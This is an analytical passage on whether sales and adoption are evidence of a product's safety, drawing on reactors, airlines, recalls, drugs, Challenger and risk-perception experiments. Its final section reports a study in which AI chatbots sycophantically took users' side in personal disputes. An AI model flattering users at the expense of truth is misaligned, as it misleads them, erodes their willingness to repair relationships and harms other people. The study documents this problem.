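Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4 that converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against values that were too large, but not this one, because Ariane 4 could not reach such a value. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed about five times as fast. On its first flight, in June 1996, the number exceeded the limit about 37 seconds after ignition. The backup computer failed first, and the main computer, which ran the same software, failed a fraction of a second later. The rocket treated the main computer's error report as flight data,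 swerved and broke up.

The calculation that failed had no use after liftoff on Ariane 5. The inquiry board thought engineers had kept it because they considered it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. Testing the guidance unit with Ariane 5's planned flight path would have exposed the fault on the ground, but nobody had done so.

Ariane 4 would have had the same clean record whether or not its software could handle larger numbers, because its flights never produced them. The record was therefore no evidence either way about this failure mode (its likelihood ratio was exactly 1), and a thousand more flights would not have changed that.

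### Orders for reactors that nobody had run

Light-water reactors are the most important case here because customers bought much larger reactors before anyone had experience with them at that size. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the nuclear reaction. In *Containing the Atom*, the historian J. Samuel Walker (1992) traces the boom in reactor sales to 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. The company expected to lose money but wanted to show that nuclear power could compete with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two firms sold a dozen plants this way in three years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

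The fixed-price offers succeeded in attracting buyers. American utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967, when nuclear plants made up almost half of all the generating capacity they bought. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) counts 44 orders in the year and a half after the fixed prices ended, from buyers who would have to pay for any overruns themselves. Philip Sporn, a former head of one of the country's largest power companies who later called the rush "the great bandwagon market," had warned that General Electric's price for Oyster Creek was based on extrapolation instead of experience.

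The plants also grew in size very quickly. Designs went from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience was limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. In the six years Oyster Creek took to enter service, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued construction permits for 38 larger plants. By the time the first full-scale plants were running, utilities had ordered 70,000 megawatts of new capacity. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian made this gap between orders and operating experience central to *Light Water*, their 1978 history of the industry. They argued that buyers and governments had treated the manufacturers' forecasts as established results.

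Repeat purchases are usually some evidence of how well a product works, because customers have used it before they buy it again. Most of the utilities buying large reactors had not yet used one, so an order in 1967 was evidence of what a utility expected from a large reactor, and perhaps of what it had heard other utilities expected.

The reactor manufacturers had a precedent in coal plants, which they had enlarged in the same way since the early 1950s. But by the late 1960s the biggest coal plants were disappointing their owners too. One utility executive said his company had hoped they would run like the old ones, but "They sure as hell don't." Large reactors also failed to deliver the expected savings. Gillespie and colleagues cite a government analysis showing that larger reactors would have been cheaper per unit of capacity if they had taken no longer to build. In practice they took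 so much longer that they cost more.

### The dispute over emergency cooling

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the products of splitting uranium are still decaying. At first this heat is roughly 7% of the reactor's full heat output. A plant that supplies 200 megawatts of electricity generates about 600 megawatts of heat when running, so it would still produce about 42 megawatts of heat just after shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt plant would produce about 210. If the cooling water escapes and isn't replaced, the fuel can melt. A molten mass five times as large has only about three times as much surface to lose heat through.

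Reactor experts were confident that a small plant's containment building would hold the radioactive material even if the fuel melted through the steel vessel around it. But manufacturers didn't enlarge the containment buildings in proportion to the reactors. By 1966 the Atomic Energy Commission's outside panel of safety experts was worried that a molten core in one of the new, larger plants could melt through the building's concrete floor. Emergency cooling, which had been one safeguard among several, became the main way to prevent a release of radiation after a pipe broke in a large plant.

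The panel drafted a letter asking for better emergency cooling and for designs that could withstand a meltdown if the cooling failed. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared the letter might harm the industry and persuaded the panel to withhold it while a task force studied the problem. In October 1967 the task force reported that nobody knew enough to be certain containment would survive a meltdown, but that existing cooling systems were reliable enough to prevent one. The AEC published the report with a press release that gave no indication of its findings.

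The boom in orders made careful review harder. The AEC's licensing staff was "swamped" with applications, according to its director, and the agency feared that long delays would disrupt the market. Manufacturers said they already had enough information to build safe plants. Raymond Fraley, the secretary of the expert panel, was less sure about the new designs' margin of safety: "Hopefully there is considerable margin but this has yet to be proven."

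The AEC planned to settle the question by deliberately draining the coolant from a small working reactor, in a project called LOFT. In 1964 it expected to do this by the winter of 1968, but by early 1970 it expected the decisive experiments to begin in late 1974. Meanwhile, engineers ran tests on a much smaller rig with an electrically heated core. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The rig was arguably a poor model of a real reactor, but the result added to the doubts. LOFT's design and construction raised further questions about emergency cooling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, says these questions led to controversial hearings, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. The AEC set new requirements in December 1973.

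LOFT ran its first such test with a nuclear core in December 1978, and the emergency cooling worked better than the official calculations had predicted. The manufacturers were therefore largely right about this safeguard. But about 70 commercial reactors were already operating in the United States by then, and neither their sales nor their years of normal operation had tested the emergency cooling.

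### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the water supply that normally cooled Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped. The plant had been in commercial service for three months. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, and cooling water drained out through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started automatically. About half of the core melted.

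The accident was not the sudden break in the largest pipe that experts had spent years arguing about. The emergency equipment worked, but the operators didn't understand what was happening well enough to leave it running. In terms of controllability, they had the means to correct the system but lacked the information.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open in a similar reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the fuel was undamaged. Davis-Besse had been running at only 9% of full power, while Three Mile Island was at 97% and so had far more heat to remove. Engineers at the company that made both reactors wanted to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

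A large reactor had melted, but the containment building, the last barrier, held, and people nearby received very little radiation. Anyone judging the paradigm by public harm could count this in its favor. But this was one accident, and the operators restored cooling before the core could melt through the vessel, so it did not show what a fully molten core would do to the building, which had been the fear in 1966.

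### Whether the best design won

Light-water reactors went on to dominate the world market, but Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this doesn't show they were the best design. When a technology improves with each use, an early lead can allow an inferior design to win. He attributed the success of light water largely to its early adoption and heavy development through the US Navy's program to power submarines.

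Suppose that each doubling of the number of plants built cuts the cost of the next by 15%. The first plant of design A costs $100 million, and the first of design B would cost $90 million. If a navy has already paid for seven plants of design A, the eighth costs only $61 million, so a utility chooses A over B. That sale lowers A's cost further, and B never catches up, even though it would have been 10% cheaper after the same number of plants. Design A would have dominated in this example whether it was slightly better or slightly worse than B, so its market share is hardly evidence that it is the better design.

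Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and says that light-water reactors blocked alternatives both safer and more economical. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* also accepts Cowan's account and notes that gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

Gillespie and colleagues disagree. They found that light-water designs were the most economical and reliable in the AEC's own experimental and demonstration plants. A sodium-cooled plant in Nebraska suffered equipment failures, and the AEC gave up on the design in 1964. The Fermi reactor near Detroit, also sodium-cooled, partly melted in 1966 after loose pieces of metal blocked its coolant. Foreign buyers had alternatives too. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to establish a gas-cooled design before giving up, according to Bupp and Derian (quoted in Atomic Insights'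 *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*).

This is a good answer to the claim that light water was clearly inferior. It's also hard to show that the alternatives would have been safer, because most of them have never operated in large fleets. But Gillespie and colleagues credit the government trials, and say that the AEC had narrowed the choice before commercial competition began. On both their account and Cowan's, the later sales added little evidence that light water was the best design. The trials also used small reactors, so they could not show how a large one would behave in a severe accident.

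### What produced the later safety record

Defenders of light-water reactors can reply that the risk turned out well. American plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. They also became much more reliable, with output rising from under 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% in the early 2000s. This is a strong record, but by the rule of three it shows with 95% confidence only that the meltdown rate is below about one in 1,300 reactor-years. At that upper limit, a fleet of 94 reactors would have a meltdown about every 14 years.

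The safety record of light-water reactors also depends on which plants are counted. Three such reactors at Fukushima in Japan, based on a General Electric design, melted down in 2011 after a tsunami cut off their power. Radioactive material escaped containment, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Counting only Western plants excludes this accident, the worst in the history of light-water reactors. Differences in siting and flood protection might justify the exclusion, but then those differences partly explain the Western record.

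The changes that followed Three Mile Island are a better explanation for the American improvement than new sales. Gillespie and colleagues note that new safety rules applied to finished reactors as well as those under construction. Operators trained on better simulators. In 1979 the industry also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate reports of incidents, so that operators in Pennsylvania could learn from a stuck valve in Ohio. New sales can't explain the improvement, because utilities bought all of the country's first generation of commercial plants between 1963 and 1975.

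Commercial motives did play a part. The accident had destroyed an expensive new plant in a few hours, and every owner knew another accident might lead the government to close the other plants. The Price-Anderson Act limited what owners could owe to the public, but it didn't protect them from losing their own reactors. Fear of such losses gave them a reason to pay for the institute and listen to it. However, they had been selling electricity from reactors for two decades before they created the institute, so the income alone had not been enough to make them do it.

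Regulators had also made a difference before the accident. In 1965 the AEC's expert panel asked whether the larger steel vessels that hold the reactor core might crack. A spokesman for Babcock & Wilcox, which made them, replied that the chance of a massive failure was zero and that "the more we build the better they will be." The AEC issued stricter guidelines for making and inspecting the vessels anyway, over the industry's objections. By July 1968 the panel was satisfied that the vessels had improved substantially. The company might eventually have made the same improvements on its own, although it had said it saw no problem.

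Inspection remained necessary decades later. In March 2002, during checks the NRC had ordered, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the high-pressure water. The plant had been selling electricity while the hole grew, and its customers had no way to notice. The regulator nearly missed it too, because it had let the owner postpone the inspection by several weeks to keep the plant running.

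## Studies of many firms and products

Case histories such as leaded gasoline and the Comet can't show how often successful products turn out to be dangerous. Suppose a historian finds 20 dangerous bestsellers, and there were no others. The rate is one in two if there were 40 bestsellers in all, but one in a thousand if there were 20,000. A list of bestsellers that turned out to be safe wouldn't show the rate either.

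To calculate a likelihood ratio, a researcher would need to take a whole population of products, including the ones nobody writes about, and find what share of the safe ones and what share of the unsafe ones succeeded. Nobody appears to have done this for technology in general. The closest studies are of airlines, cars and prescription drugs, because governments keep records of what goes wrong with them. Some of these studies measure success by profits or stock prices instead of sales, so this section counts those as commercial success too.

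### Airlines

Aviation comes close to meeting all four conditions for sales to carry information about safety, so if buyers punish danger anywhere, they should do it there. Official investigators publish the cause of a crash, and passengers can often choose another airline. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) adds that airlines can hardly conceal an accident that kills someone or badly damages a plane. Newspapers also cover deaths in plane crashes far more heavily than other deaths. By Arnold Barnett's count, reported in *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), The New York Times ran 138 front-page stories for every 1,000 deaths on commercial jets in the year to September 1989, compared with 2.3 for AIDS and 0.02 for cancer.

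In the 1990 study, Rose asked whether profitable airlines have fewer accidents. The data covered 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986, which averaged 1.3 accidents a year each. Rose assumed that accidents arrive at random, at a rate that depends on the airline's circumstances:

expected accidents = flights × e^(b₀ + b₁m + …)

Here *m* is the airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue) in the previous year. The dots stand for other things that affect risk, such as the airline's experience, the average length of its flights, how often it flew abroad, and the year. Because the margin is from the year before, the cost of a crash can't be the reason it was low.

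Airlines with margins one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher had about 7% fewer accidents. At early-1980s rates, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would have an accident about every 19 months instead of every 17 or 18, a difference too small for passengers to notice. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. Location mattered far more, with Alaskan carriers having about three and a half times as many accidents per flight as comparable carriers elsewhere.

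When Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, the estimated effect of profits on safety became larger and more precise. This suggests that the link isn't just a result of good managers producing both profits and safety, and that an airline short of money spends less on things like maintenance and training. Profits would then be evidence of safety because they help pay for it, even if passengers never reward the safer airline.

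The link between profits and accidents was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect among the six largest. Rose also studied incidents, which are hazards that don't end in death, serious injury or major damage. Among small carriers, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents, but among the largest, higher margins went with more reports. That might mean only that careful airlines report more. Even so, profits were least informative about the safety of the largest airlines. Rose suggests that regulators may watch those airlines more closely, or that large airlines can more easily pay for safety in a bad year.

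A later study by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, it found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7% lower. Madsen's explanation is that managers close to a target may cut safety spending slightly to reach it, without consciously deciding to take a risk. If so, a company that reliably hits its targets could be more dangerous than one with erratic results.

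### What passengers and investors do after a crash

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared airlines' traffic after a fatal crash with the traffic expected without one. It found almost no loss of passengers after crashes between 1960 and 1977, when the government controlled fares and routes. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airlines lost 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, spread over four months. That is about 1% of a year's traffic, and the estimate is so uncertain that the true loss might be zero.

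Across 62 plane crashes with passengers on board, the airline's share price fell by an average of 1.3% on the first trading day after the crash. Over two days the average loss was 1.5%, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman call these losses quite small relative to what a crash costs society.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, asked whether investors distinguish between airlines that caused a crash and those that didn't. According to Rose's 1991 review, they found that shares fell by about 2.3% over two days after 34 crashes that involved pilot error, and by about half as much after 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault. They concluded that investors penalize only airlines that are to blame, but Rose points out that the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant. Higher insurance premiums accounted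 for a third to a half of the loss in the pilot-error cases, so part of the penalty came from insurers rather than passengers.

Two crashes of the DC-10 airliner suggest that crashes deter passengers only briefly, if at all. One killed 273 people in Chicago in May 1979. Shares in McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, fell about 10% in four days, and another 10% when the government grounded every DC-10. But on 18 routes that researchers studied, passengers were no less likely to fly on DC-10s in the six months after the crash than in the six months before. After another DC-10 crashed in Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked one avoided it for two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were within 10% of their earlier level.

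Some economists would say that passengers who return this quickly are being sensible. Everyone already knows that planes occasionally crash, so one more crash may not reveal much about an airline. Suppose a traveler thinks there is a 5% chance that an airline is twice as dangerous as normal. A crash is twice as likely at such an airline, so it should raise the 5% only to about 10%. Rose argues that a weak reaction could mean either that airlines fear for their reputations so much that they never skimp on safety, and a crash is just bad luck, or that passengers can't judge safety at all. Scheraga and Ornstein took the less hopeful view in *Market forces and airline safety*, concluding that falls in share prices after crashes don't directly motivate airlines to be safer.

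An observer can't tell how safe an airline is from its sales. The largest US airlines' traffic grew by about 7.5% a year between 1975 and 1985, so an airline that lost 1% of a year's passengers after a fatal crash would usually still have grown. Across the whole industry, safety did improve as traffic grew. The accident rate was 54% lower in the ten years after deregulation in 1978 than in the ten years before. But it had been falling at a similar pace since the 1950s, and Rose attributes much of the long-term improvement to better technology.

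Researchers can sometimes find differences in safety by pooling the records of many airlines. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins studied 19 airlines that began flying jets after deregulation. From 1979 to 1986, only three of the 19 had a crash that killed passengers, so each of the other 16 would have looked safe judged by its own record. Yet the risk of death on the new airlines as a group was one in 870,000 flights, compared with one in 11.8 million on established airlines. Even a whole industry's records can leave doubt about the rarest harms, however. Three crashes are too few to measure the gap in death risk well, and William Evans found that new airlines had only about half as many accidents of all kinds as established ones, other things being equal.

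### Recalls

In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that major car recalls cost shareholders much more than the repairs did. Marcus and Bromiley (1988), in *The Rationale for Regulation*, put the loss at nearly seven times the direct cost of the recall, and Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, puts it at twelve times. Investors would have reason to react this strongly if they expected customers to leave, and sales would then be a decent guide to whether a carmaker's products have serious defects.

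The finding has not held up well. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reanalyzed the data in 1988. They corrected the classification of some recalls and dropped those that came too close to another recall, because either could have moved the share price. Of the 29 that remained, only one had a significant effect on the company's shares.

Marcus and Bromiley collected their own sample. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, Stephan (2018) studied recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles. The table compares the results over the same window of 11 trading days. The figure for Marcus and Bromiley is the sum of their daily averages.

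| Study | Recalls | Period | Average change in share value, from 5 days before to 5 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrell and Peltzman | 63 | 1975–1981 | −2.5% |
| Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly | 29 | 1975–1981 | −0.3% |
| Marcus and Bromiley | 119 | Eight years between 1967 and 1983 | −1.1% |
| Stephan | 201 | 1980–2016 | +0.3% |

In Marcus and Bromiley's sample, most of the loss had disappeared by the eighth day. Chrysler, which was close to bankruptcy for part of the period, accounted for much of the loss. Its shares fell by 1.09% on the day of a recall, compared with 0.06% for General Motors. Shares rose in about 39% of cases, so a manager who followed a few recalls could easily have concluded that investors didn't mind them.

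The small reaction might be reasonable here too. Marcus and Bromiley cite an estimate that vehicle defects cause only about 4% of accidents, and most of those involve brakes or tires, which owners are supposed to maintain. But recalls show that safety defects are common in products that sell well. Between 1972 and 1977, American carmakers recalled more cars than they made. Customers had bought those cars, and the sales had not revealed the defects.

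Jovanovic makes the best case that reputation matters, with a model that takes Jarrell and Peltzman's twelvefold loss at face value. In the model, a firm's reputation grows with the time since its last recall, and accounts for about 8.3% of the value of firms that make cars and other transportation equipment. Yet consumers get only 26% of the benefit they would get if they could hold sellers to a promised level of quality. So even if Jarrell and Peltzman were right, the penalty would be much too small to make firms take as much care as their customers would want.

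Buyers may also buy less from companies that were not at fault. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2009), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, studied the toy recalls of 2007. Companies that had recalled nothing lost sales, while a company that recalled one type of toy did not lose a disproportionate share of sales of its other types. Klein and Leffler described this kind of industry-wide loss, which gives each firm less reason to avoid poor quality.

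Recalls seem to improve safety. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, followed 27 carmakers from 1995 to 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. Carmakers may have been learning from the defects as well as trying to avoid the expense of recalls. Either way, someone had to find the defect first, and the US regulator relies partly on accident victims and worried owners to report defects.

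### Prescription drugs

Drugs are a harder test for the argument from sales, because companies must show that a drug works and is reasonably safe before selling it in the United States. If a harm appears later, clinical trials, expert reviewers and the first buyers all missed it.

Karen Lasser and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, followed 548 drugs that the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999. By 2000, 56 of the drugs (about 10%) had received a new black box warning, the strongest the FDA puts on a label, or left the market for safety reasons. Sixteen of the 56 left the market. Many of the drugs were still new, so Lasser and colleagues estimated that a drug's chance of either outcome over 25 years was 20%. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of approval, and half of the new warnings came within seven.

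In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) counted less severe safety alerts as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals. They looked at 222 treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a typical follow-up of nearly 12 years, 71 of the treatments (32%) had at least one of these events. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

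About half of the 71 treatments that eventually had an event still had a clean record 4.2 years after approval. At that point, roughly 36 of the 187 treatments without an event would go on to have one, or 19%, compared with 32% at the start. A treatment that never has an event is therefore about twice as likely to have four clean years as one that eventually does, a likelihood ratio of 2. That makes a clean record useful evidence, but these were treatments that doctors, companies and the FDA were all checking for problems.

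Most of these events were not disasters. Only three of the 222 treatments left the market, and a new warning may only identify patients who should avoid a drug. The two studies also count all approved drugs, not just bestsellers, so they can't show whether popular drugs are safer than unpopular ones. Comparing the two groups would be difficult because rare side effects are more likely to be found in drugs that many people take.

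### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as an arthritis treatment that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. Sales reached about $2.5 billion a year by 2001 and stayed near that level until Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Vioxx was one of 14 prescription drugs to leave the market since 1996, according to *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure* (Zhang, 2006).

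In 2000, a trial with about 8,000 patients found that those who took Vioxx had roughly four times as many heart attacks as those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and Vioxx kept selling while the question remained open.

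The proof came from a trial of 2,586 people that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Half took Vioxx and half a placebo. For every 100 people who took Vioxx for a year, there were 1.5 heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 0.78 in the placebo group. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of treatment.

A doctor with 100 patients on Vioxx would therefore have seen about three such events every two years, instead of three every four years without the drug. Many of those patients were old enough that a heart attack was no surprise, and neither the doctor nor the patient could have known whether Vioxx had caused it. About 20 million Americans took the drug. At the rates in the trial, if a million of them had taken it for a year, about 15,000 would have had one of these events, including about 7,800 who would have had one anyway.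 Counting users, or heart attacks among users, would not have shown that the drug caused the other 7,200.

The trial could prove in 2,586 people what use by 20 million had not, because it recorded what happened to every participant and compared those taking Vioxx with similar people who weren't. Ordinary use can provide the same kind of evidence if someone collects and compares the records. David Graham and colleagues (2005) linked prescriptions to heart attacks in the existing files of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer that also runs hospitals. They found that people taking Vioxx had about 59% higher odds of serious heart disease than people taking Celebrex, a similar painkiller.

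Some harms can be detected without such a careful comparison. If a drug causes sudden liver failure in healthy young people, doctors will find the first few cases strange enough to report. But trials before approval usually include only a few thousand patients, which is too few to detect very rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the rule of three implies only that its rate is probably below one in 1,000. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 50,000 will almost certainly appear only after the drug is on sale, so finding harms this rare does require many people to use the product.

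Adoption therefore provides evidence about a product's safety only if someone monitors the users. Two drugs could have identical sales and no known side effects, but if researchers had followed a million users of one and none of the other, only the first drug's sales would be much evidence of its safety. The timing of the monitoring also matters. Graham and colleagues could compare Vioxx with Celebrex because many patients were taking each, whereas the researchers who studied leaded gasoline started too late to have such a comparison group.

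## Controlled experiments on success, approval and judged risk

On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. The shuttle came back each time, and NASA kept flying. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its seven astronauts. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA officials had taken the success of earlier flights as evidence of safety. He compared this to Russian roulette, where the fact that the first shot "got off safely is little comfort for the ..."

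The shuttle had completed 24 missions by then. NASA's managers put the chance of losing one at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights were almost certain if the managers were right, but still 79% likely if the engineers were. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so the flights were very weak evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'.

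The damaged rings were better evidence. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three." Feynman objected that engineers use this term for a structure that carries its expected load undamaged. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal traffic, the design has failed, even if the bridge is still standing. The designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others.

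NASA also loosened its definition of failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, because a crack can grow until the blade breaks. Inspectors found many cracked blades in the shuttle's main engines, but some people at NASA argued for counting only blades that had broken completely. The engines had a perfect record only by that definition, though Feynman allowed that inspections might catch every crack in time.

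### Near misses and luck

A near miss is an event in which chance helped to prevent a failure. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

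In these ratings, the manager gets credit for luck. In an example with invented numbers, half of all managers are careful and half are careless, and their projects turn out as follows:

| Outcome | Chance with a careful manager | Chance with a careless manager | Even odds that the manager is careful become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 93% | 50% | 65% |
| Near miss | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Failure | 2% | 20% | 9% |

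Dillon and Tinsley's participants judged a manager after a near miss much as they did after a success. Someone who knows only the outcome should think almost as badly of the manager after a near miss as after a failure.

An observer who knows exactly what the manager knew and decided has even less reason to judge the decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions and gambles to people and told them how each had turned out. The participants understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome was no further evidence of how good the decision was. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

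Experience doesn't seem to remove outcome bias. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which professional pilots read about decisions such as landing in freezing rain without a report on how well planes could brake. In one version the plane stopped safely, and in the other it overshot the runway. The outcome affected how the pilots rated the decision's quality and risk, and how likely they said they were to do the same.

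In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who had learned of a near miss chose riskier options than people who hadn't. Some of this could be reasonable, because learning that a system survived one hazard gives slightly more reason to think it will survive the next. But the participants seemed to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A safety review that collected only managers' estimates could therefore miss the change.

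People's reactions also depend on how they interpret the near miss. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks, while seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened made them more cautious. Describing an eroded ring as a seal that was beginning to fail, rather than as one that held, would probably have made NASA more careful.

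Most of these participants judged written scenarios with nothing at stake, so the experiments can't show how large the bias is in a real company. But people who worked for NASA made the same mistake as the students, and the shuttle's history suggests that managers also make it when lives are at stake. Revenue can also look the same after a near miss as after a clean success, as the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse showed.

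### From high benefit to low risk

People who hear that a product sells well learn that buyers find it useful, but they usually learn nothing about its near misses. Hearing that it is useful may be enough to make it seem safer. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology by their overall feeling about it, which they called the affect heuristic. A technology that people like will then seem both useful and safe. The researchers argued that in reality risks and benefits tend to rise together, because people rarely tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless.

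In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants. Some had about five seconds for each rating, too little time for careful analysis. If people rely more on their feelings when hurried, time pressure should make their risk and benefit ratings more negatively correlated. This happened for 19 of the 23 items. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

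The main experiment, which tested cause and effect, had 213 University of Oregon students rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology and rated the technologies again. Depending on the group, the texts claimed that the benefits were high, the benefits were low, the risks were high or the risks were low. No text discussed both risks and benefits.

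Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about the benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, changes in risk and benefit ratings had a correlation of −0.75.

Individual students were much less predictable. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as the theory predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

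The finding has held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows how much, on the 10-point scale, participants changed their rating of the quality that the text didn't discuss.

| What the text claimed | Average change in the other rating |
|---|---|
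| Benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

The experiment in the first row is the closest to an inference from sales, and it shows a real but modest effect. Both groups that read about benefits lowered their risk ratings, so part of the fall may come from people answering the same question twice. The gap between those two groups was about half a point. The result in the second row goes against the theory, which predicted that a technology would seem riskier once people learned it wasn't very useful.

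The nuclear texts came especially close to describing commercial success. In one version, nuclear power already produced a substantial proportion of the country's electricity, and in another it produced only a small percentage. A reader of the first might have reasoned that the government would have shut down such a large industry if it were very dangerous. That inference from the industry's track record might be fair. Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor Finucane and colleagues showed that feelings cause the effect. Deliberate reasoning could produce the same ratings, and so could a habit of reading "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good."

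Customers' confidence in a popular product isn't independent evidence that it is safe. If people trust the product partly because they find it useful, citing both its sales and its customers' trust counts some of the same evidence twice.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to please users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 models on requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models disagreed in 51% of cases.

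The researchers then ran two experiments on how this affects users. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read an AI's response. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. In both, the researchers randomly assigned each participant an AI that took their side or one that told them they were wrong. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI.

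| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Their own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Their willingness to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

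Participants therefore preferred the AI that made them less willing to apologize. They didn't seem to notice its sycophancy, since they called it objective or fair about as often as they did the other AI. The four conditions for sales to reveal danger were not all met, because these users were unlikely to trace a damaged friendship to the chatbot, and the other person in the dispute, who bore part of the harm, wasn't a customer.

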